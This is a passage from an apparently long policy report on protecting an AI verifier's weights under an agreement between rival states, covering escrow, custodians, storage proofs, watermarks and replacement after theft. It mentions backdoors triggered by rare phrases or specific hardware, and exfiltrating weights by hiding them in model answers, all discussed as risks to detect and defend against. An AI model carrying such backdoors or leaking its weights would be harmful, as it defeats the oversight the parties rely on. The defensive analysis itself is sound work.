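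Wang's scheme needs every custodian to cooperate, so a single one that sided with B could block the release. It also assumes that the notary is honest and that the custodians don't conspire. Once somebody has unlocked the asset, destroying a secret no longer protects it. Wang's remedy is to move the asset to a new key, which works for cryptocurrency because the old key then controls nothing. This wouldn't work for the verifier, because A would still have the decrypted weights.

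### Requiring a second confirmation

Prost's *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) discusses the timing problem. Existing switches are triggered by an owner's silence, whether or not the owner has died. A short delay can therefore open the estate of somebody who is travelling or in hospital, while a long one holds up every genuine inheritance.

Prost's answer is to require a second step. People who believe the owner has died stake money on that claim, and the owner has a set time to prove them wrong. If the owner doesn't, a first group of custodians publishes one secret. Someone from a second group must then supply another, which they can read only from a physical object, such as a glass disc with a random microscopic surface that exists in three to five copies. If nobody does, the process stops and the people who staked money get it back, minus a fee. A false alarm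 that the owner never notices therefore ends without a release. Prost has not yet tested the disc, but the two-step procedure doesn't depend on it.

For the verifier, the second step could be a visit to C's site by inspectors from a neutral state. They could see whether the building had burned down or its guards were turning A's staff away. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 20, the yearly chance of a false release under the two-miss rule would fall from 2% to 0.1%. But B could also obstruct the inspectors. If there were a 10% chance that they couldn't reach the site or wouldn't give a finding, A would go without the weights in one real denial out of ten.

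### Forcing a release or preventing one

Anyone who would receive the weights has a motive to stop the signal. Prost considers the equivalent attack on an inheritance, in which an heir bribes the operators of the ledger to ignore the owner's proof of life until time runs out. He recommends custodians who have nothing to gain from the estate, and a waiting period of several weeks because a longer blockade costs more. A long wait is a weaker defence against a state. If A bribed an official at C's facility to invent a safety problem, keeping the site closed for three weeks might cost little more than keeping it closed for one.

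An attacker can also interfere with the clocks instead of the signal. Li and colleagues point out that custodians may release a secret early if someone attacks the servers that set their computers' clocks. The verifier's custodians should compare several independent clocks before they treat an answer as late.

Custodians might pool their shares before any signal is missed. Prost warns that they can do this at any time without leaving a trace, and Stengele and colleagues accept that no design can stop members from communicating privately. Deposits are supposed to discourage this. But if each of five custodians deposited $10 million and any three could recover the key, a buyer would have to offer three of them a little over $30 million in total, even if they were certain to lose their deposits. That is a small sum for a state that wants to defeat an arms agreement. Deposits can also punish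 honest custodians. Li and colleagues describe how a dishonest person who sets up the shares could publish false check values, which would make correct shares look wrong.

B may instead want to shut A out without triggering the release. In Prost's protocol, a thief who steals the key used to prove the owner is alive can block the inheritance after the owner dies. Similarly, if B obtained the key that the verifier's machine uses to sign its answers, B could keep the timer from starting while denying A access. A therefore needs some way to object even when the signal looks normal.

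### The WikiLeaks cables

The 2011 leak of American diplomatic cables shows how little anyone can do once both the ciphertext and its key are public. WikiLeaks had about 251,000 of these cables and had been releasing them in small batches, with the names of informants removed.

NDTV's *WikiLeaks* (2011) reports that in the summer of 2010, WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, gave the full set to the Guardian newspaper by briefly placing an encrypted file on an obscure website. David Leigh, a Guardian journalist, received the password. A few months later, when Assange was in legal trouble and the WikiLeaks website was under attack, WikiLeaks posted a huge archive of its earlier publications so that people could still get them. The archive also contained an unexplained encrypted file called "z.gpg", which the same password opened.

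In February 2011 Leigh published a book about WikiLeaks that included the password. Nothing happened for six months. Then, on 25 August, the German newspaper Der Freitag reported that the file was in circulation and that its password had been published. The newspaper gave neither the password nor the file's name, but by 31 August Twitter users were hinting at both, and within hours links to the decrypted cables appeared. By the next morning anyone could download them from several file-sharing sites.

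WikiLeaks and the Guardian blamed each other, as Journalism.co.uk reported in *WikiLeaks accuses Guardian over unredacted cables leak*. WikiLeaks accused Leigh of negligence and said the Guardian had broken a confidentiality agreement, which its editor had signed in July 2010. It also blamed Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former colleague of Assange, for revealing the connection between the password and the file. Domscheit-Berg told CNN that he had found the connection by chance and alerted Der Freitag.

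The Guardian replied that WikiLeaks had said the password would expire within hours, and that the book didn't give the file's location. It added that WikiLeaks had raised no concerns when the book appeared and had seven months afterwards to remove the files. Leigh said that the file in circulation was not the one he had received.

Both sides made mistakes. Leigh printed a real password when an invented one would have served his readers as well. WikiLeaks used one password for two files and let one of the files spread. The Guardian's point about the seven months is weaker than it sounds, because WikiLeaks could delete only its own copies, not those others had already downloaded. If each file had had a different password, the one in the book would not have opened "z.gpg".

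In *Wikileaking a Cryptography Lesson*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze traces the disaster to a common confusion between two kinds of key. He explains that a login password becomes useless once its owner changes it, but a decryption key can stay as valuable as the secret it protects for as long as someone has the old ciphertext. If Leigh's account is accurate, he mistook a decryption key for a login password.

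If custodians released a verifier's key after a false alarm, they couldn't take it back by resetting the timer or replacing every share. WikiLeaks spread its archive widely to keep an opponent from cutting off access, which is much the same reason A would want a copy nearby.

### Software escrow and Microsoft's Swiss deposit

Companies that depend on someone else's software already use a slower form of release, called software escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, and the customer can claim it if the supplier goes bankrupt, abandons the product or stops maintaining it as promised. The agent typically forwards the claim to the supplier, which has a set period to object, often about ten working days. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides settle or an arbitrator or court decides. A customer that obtains the code may usually use it only to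 keep its own systems running.

The verifier's parties could adopt the written conditions and the right to object, but ten working days is far too long for a 72-hour verdict. They couldn't rely on usage limits, because no court could reliably stop A from studying the weights in private.

Microsoft made a similar promise on 30 April 2025, when European governments were worried that Washington might cut them off from American cloud services. It said it would contest in court any government order to suspend its European operations. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it lost in court.

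The legal side of the promise has advanced further than the deposit. In November 2025 Microsoft signed an agreement with Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs cloud services for the German public sector. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) notes that the agreement followed American sanctions on an international court in The Hague. According to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025), the trigger is sanctions that restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. Delos would then have the right to obtain and use the necessary code, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*.

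Microsoft's late 2025 list of completed commitments did not include the Swiss repository. In February, Microsoft (2026) was still using the future tense: "We will store back-up copies of our code". That spring, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reviewed the first year of the promises in *One year on*. They report that the pledge to go to court is now in contracts with European governments, and they describe the Delos partnership, but they don't mention the repository.

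A right to use code is of little use if the code is still in the country that has just forbidden its export. Even with the code, a partner would need time. Arvato Systems, which is helping to build Delos, calls the agreement a "theoretical safeguard" in *National cloud providers announce increased cooperation* and expects a move to Delos to be complex and slow, and to leave out some Microsoft services. A verifier would be much easier to restart because it is one finished file, but only if A already had the file, chips that had been inspected, and staff who had practised restarting it.

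Customers can also reduce their need for a release by running more of the system themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* that in October 2026 Microsoft began letting customers keep the master key to their data on their own hardware, and announced AI tools that work fully offline in a customer's own data centre. Such arrangements protect an ordinary customer better than a deposit in Switzerland, but for A they would amount to having a running copy from the start, with all the risks that brings for B.

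### Releasing access instead of the weights

A release doesn't have to give A possession of the weights. Microsoft lets qualified governments examine its source code inside secure centres, including one in Ireland. Under the agreement with Delos, the code would run in one SAP-managed environment under European control, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*.

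The parties could keep inspected chips and an encrypted copy of the weights at a standby site in D, a state that neither A nor B controls. If C denied A access, the custodians would send their key shares to the approved machines at D's site. In Blaze's terms, A would get a login to submit cases there, but not a decryption key. When C restored access, D could cancel the login and wipe the machines.

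This makes false alarms much less harmful. With a weekly signal and a one-miss rule, the parties should expect about one false alarm a year. If each false alarm opened D's site for a week, and a copy running there had a 1% chance per year of being stolen, false alarms would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. Sending A the key each time would give away the weights in 65% of years. The parties could therefore use a timer of a day or two, which is short enough for a 72-hour verdict. The main weakness is that D can also refuse access. B might also set off false alarms on purpose if it had a spy at D's site and none at C's.

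A small panel could rule on each complaint before a copy is released. A would complain to the panel, C would have perhaps 12 hours to answer, and the panel would decide within another 12. The panel could distinguish an accident, such as a fire, from a deliberate refusal, and it could hear A's objection even when the signal looked normal. However, either rival could try to bribe, threaten or delay the panel.

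The agreement has to say what happens if the panel misses its deadline. A would gain by delaying the panel if a missed deadline gave access to the weights, and B would gain if it kept them closed. D's site should open unless the panel objects, since D can close it again, but the key should go to A only if the panel finds that every site has deliberately refused access. By then the agreement would probably be close to collapse, and a verdict from A's own copy would do little to convince B, so the parties might reasonably decide never to release the weights.

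## Detecting missing, altered and undeclared copies

Parties that rely on several copies of a verifier need to know that each copy still exists and is unchanged, and that nobody has secretly made another. A custodian can easily prove that it holds a file, and comparing copies exposes many changes, but no test can prove that a secret copy doesn't exist.

### Missing copies

A custodian can lose an archived copy without noticing, or delete it and say nothing. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, and custodians replace a lost copy as soon as they discover the loss. With yearly checks, a loss goes unnoticed for six months on average, which adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance that the copy is missing when someone needs it. Weekly checks reduce this to about 0.05 points.

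If inspectors asked for the same checksum every week, the custodian could write it down and delete the file. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, describe a simple way to prevent this. Before delivering the file, its owner picks a set of random keys and uses each one to calculate a different fingerprint of the whole file. At each check the owner reveals a new key, and the custodian must return the matching fingerprint, which it can calculate only from the complete file. Juels and Kaliski consider this too slow for large archives, because the custodian has to read the whole file each time. It would work well for a verifier, since fast drives can read the file in minutes and 520 keys would last for ten years of weekly checks.

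Their own method, called a proof of retrievability, reads only a small part of the file. The owner encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, that look the same as the encrypted blocks around them. At each check, the custodian must return the sentinels from a few positions. If the custodian has lost 20% of the file, each sentinel has a one-in-five chance of revealing the loss, so the chance that 100 sentinels all fail to reveal it is about 1 in 5 billion. An error-correcting code repairs damage too small for the sentinels to reveal. These additions typically make the file about 15% larger.

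Juels and Kaliski point out that a custodian can pass a check and still refuse to hand over the file. But regular checks make a false excuse less believable. If C passed on Monday and reports the file lost on Tuesday, just after A has asked for an inspection, A has good reason to suspect that C is withholding it.

Several custodians could also share one file and fetch it whenever inspectors ask. *Proof of Replication* (Benet, Dalrymple and Greco, 2017) addresses this problem for networks that pay providers to store data. Its method encodes each copy with a different key. Encoding takes at least ten times as long as an honest answer, so a provider that has kept only one encoded copy can't produce the others in time. *Proofs of Replicated Storage Without Timing Assumptions* (Damgård, Ganesh and Orlandi, 2018) constructs a proof that doesn't depend on how fast the provider answers.

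The verifier's parties could get much the same result by encrypting each site's copy with a different key. A custodian without the keys can't turn one site's ciphertext into another's. Benet and colleagues rejected this approach for public networks because a provider might also be the customer and so know the keys.

These proofs show that a custodian is using enough disk space, but not where the disks are. All the ciphertexts could be in one building, with the other sites relaying the questions to it. Fisch (2018), in *PoReps*, adds that no such proof can guarantee that the copies won't all be lost together. For example, a custodian could encrypt them all again with one extra key, then lose that key. Fisch's answer is to ensure that a provider gains no significant advantage from such tricks. That may deter a company that wants to save money, but not a state that wants the backups to fail.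 Inspectors should therefore connect their own equipment directly to the drives at each site. They would still need restoration tests to show that each copy can run.

### Altered copies

Comparing a stored copy's checksum with the approved one is enough to show whether the copy has been altered, provided A and B both trust the record of the approved checksum. If they dispute that record, two other copies that match each other are good evidence of what they approved.

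A running copy is harder to check, because the software around the weights also affects its answers. With a second running copy, the parties can submit the same material at both sites and compare the answers. Standard test questions would reveal a crude change, such as replacing the verifier with a smaller model. They probably wouldn't reveal a hidden rule triggered by a certain phrase, because they are unlikely to contain that phrase.

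The parties should therefore repeat real cases. If the verifier carries out 20 inspections a year, a second site could repeat them all, and B would have to alter both sites in the same way to escape notice. If the second site repeated one case in four at random, a single falsified verdict would have a 75% chance of going unnoticed, and four falsified verdicts would have a 32% chance of all going unnoticed. To repeat the cases, the second site could load its copy for a few days every three months, which exposes the weights for less time than running it all year.

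### Why identical weights can give different answers

Rounding complicates these comparisons. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks and all the text that follows.

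Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA chip, keeping each model's weights, prompts and software the same. Depending on the model and the test, the models produced different text on at least two of the chip types for 31% to 100% of the problems. The researchers then wrote software that performs most additions in a set order. This removed every difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the text still differed for one problem.

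Cooper and colleagues also had a false alarm. One model's standard prompt included the date, so test runs on different days gave different text for up to 38% of problems. Operators at two verifier sites would have to keep details like this the same before they could treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

Exact comparison is also possible with ordinary software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied this with agreements between rival states in mind. Chips of the same type gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same software and settings and processed the same number of inputs at once, except in a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduces the calculations of several NVIDIA chips, so inspectors wouldn't need the same hardware.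 The largest complete test used a model with four billion weights, far fewer than a verifier might have.

If the operators don't record all these details, inspectors can still look for differences larger than rounding would cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model and a trusted reference were given the same random seed, over 98% of their word choices matched. The comparison reliably detected compression to four bits per weight within 300 words or word parts. Small changes were harder to detect when the model and the reference ran on different chips. A rule triggered by a rare phrase would barely affect such averages.

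Someone could also exploit hardware differences on purpose. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reported in November that the security company CertiK had built a model that behaves differently on different hardware although its weights are identical. The checksums at two sites with different hardware would match even if the model behaved differently at each. A and B should therefore repeat their tests before anyone installs a new type of chip.

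*EigenAI* (2026) argues that reproducible answers require the same chip design at every site. Using the same design makes answers much easier to compare, but the parties would then depend on one supplier.

### Undeclared copies

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so no test of a custodian's copy can show that it is the only one. Storage proofs can show that the custodian has at least one copy. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. An inspector can prove that an undeclared copy exists by finding it on a stolen drive, but can't rule one out even after searching a thousand empty drives.

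According to Scher and Thiergart, verifying how a model is used requires that the parties know of every running copy and that every known copy is under the agreed oversight. Testing declared copies helps only with the second requirement. To meet the first, they would confine the weights to a few watched sites. In 2024 they estimated that it would take one to five years to make such sites secure enough, including against the country that runs them.

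They also suggest, more speculatively, running one small part of the model only in a monitored data centre, so that nobody can use the rest without it. This would reveal every use of the verifier, but whoever controlled that data centre could deny access to everyone. Monitoring the world's chips instead might be feasible, though very difficult, if running a model took more than about 64 of the most advanced ones. A verifier with a trillion weights might need only 25, which a state could probably hide.

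The parties can still gather partial evidence. Logs can record who read the file, when someone decrypted it and how much data left the site. Because a custodian could rewrite its own log, each entry should include a fingerprint of the one before, and A and B should receive every entry immediately. The total amount of data sent is especially informative. If only 20 gigabytes have left a site over its network in five years, nobody has sent out a two-terabyte verifier that way, or even a version compressed to 500 gigabytes, though somebody could have carried out a copy on a drive.

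Inspectors can also concentrate on the few machines where custodians allow the weights to be decrypted. The custodians can match each release of the decryption key to a scheduled inspection and investigate any that doesn't fit. This check is useful only if the key never leaks from a machine, which confidential computing can't guarantee when the machine is in a hostile host's building.

When the parties close a site or retire a version, they need to erase the weights securely. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is, and overwriting a solid-state drive can miss spare areas that the drive manages itself. Destroying the key is enough for encrypted copies, but shredding is safest for drives that held readable weights. If a machine has to stay in service, inspectors can fill its whole memory with fresh random data and then have the machine send all of it back. A machine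 that returns everything has no room left for the weights, provided the inspectors know its true capacity. None of these methods shows whether someone copied the weights before the erasure.

People may report copies that technical checks miss. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower protections and staff interviews could be in place within a year, because neither needs new technology. A technician who helped copy the weights might talk if another country offered asylum.

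A long period without an alarm is less reassuring when more sites hold copies. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of theft each year and inspectors notice half of all thefts. After ten years without an alarm, the chance that somebody has an undeclared copy is about 5% with one site and 14% with three.

### Marking copies to trace a leak

If each custodian's copy carried a different hidden mark, the owner could trace a leaked copy to its source. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes how to mark a model by rearranging its weights. Just as 3a + 5b equals 5b + 3a, swapping two of a model's internal units together with their connections doesn't change its output. The owner gives each recipient a different arrangement and keeps a record of it. Each type of mark in the paper took less than two minutes to insert in a model with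 70 billion weights, and marks in a smaller model survived compression and further training. But a thief who knows the method can rearrange the weights again, and the owner could then tell that the copy was unauthorised but not who had leaked it.

Marks that are harder to remove generally have to change the weights themselves. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) alter some of the weights that represent words and add noise elsewhere to hide the marks from recipients who compare copies. Such changes can reduce a model's accuracy. The small models tested in *ZK-Trace* (2026) lost about five to six percentage points when marked.

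Recipients can also work together to find the marks in their copies. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers marks that make each copy give a special answer to certain secret questions. Recipients can find these questions by running their copies side by side and looking for answers that differ. B could do this with its own copy and one stolen from C. To counter this, the paper proposes giving each copy a random selection from a common set of marks, so that some marks appear in several copies.

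Marking conflicts with keeping every copy identical. Each marked version has its own checksum and needs its own approval, and A might suspect that the mark in B's copy hides something else. If marks affected the verdicts, two sites could reach different conclusions about the same evidence. Even rearranging the weights can cause small differences, presumably because it changes the order of additions. Fernandez and colleagues measured a distortion of 0.2% to 1.8% in the generated text. Inspectors who know the arrangement could reverse it inside an approved machine and check that the result matches the original weights, but they would have to do this for every copy.

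The parties could instead put the mark outside the weights, for example in unused space at the end of the file or in the order of its blocks on the drive. If each site's copy has its own encryption key, a stolen ciphertext can be traced to its site. Anyone who decrypts the file can remove these marks, but they leave the approved weights unchanged. Stronger marks would probably add little, because the owner can read a mark only after obtaining the leaked copy, which a state would keep hidden.

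### Replacing the verifier after a theft

Changing the keys doesn't help once a thief has readable weights, so the parties have to retire the model:

1. They stop relying on its verdicts, unless human inspectors can confirm them.
2. They find and close the leak, since the thief could otherwise take the replacement too.
3. They train a new verifier with different data and, if possible, a different design, because retraining in the same way could reproduce the old blind spots. They then search the old model for inputs that fool it and check how many also fool the new one.
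4. A and B approve the new model, create new keys and deliver it to every site.
5. They recheck the verdicts given since the earliest likely date of the theft, and then destroy the old copies.

The number of sites has little effect on the cost of replacing the model once. Suppose training and approval cost $100 million, and delivering, installing and testing the model costs $2 million per site. A replacement then costs $102 million with one site and $106 million with three. But theft is more likely with three sites. If each site has a 1% yearly chance of theft and the parties discover every theft, the expected cost of replacements over ten years is about $10 million with one site and $32 million with three.

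Extra sites can also slow the replacement. If one joint team needs a week at each site, three sites take three weeks. Three teams could finish in one week, but that would require three times as many trusted inspectors. Until the last site switches to the new version, B can still try to get a verdict from the version it has studied, so it has a reason to delay the work there. The agreement should set a date after which verdicts from the old version no longer count.

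Training takes much longer than delivery, so the parties could prepare a reserve verifier in advance. They would train it on different data, approve it and store it encrypted without using it for inspections. After a theft, they could have it working within weeks. The reserve would need its own keys and preferably its own storage sites, because it would be useless if a thief took both models.

Regular replacement also protects against slow thefts. A thief could smuggle a model's weights out by hiding them in its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that checking the answers could make this take more than 200 days instead of about one, even on a server that sends out roughly as much data each day as the weights contain. If the parties replaced such a model every six months, a thief at one site would not finish copying a version before it was replaced.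 A thief who divided the work among three sites would need about 67 days, and could then use the model for almost four months before the next replacement.
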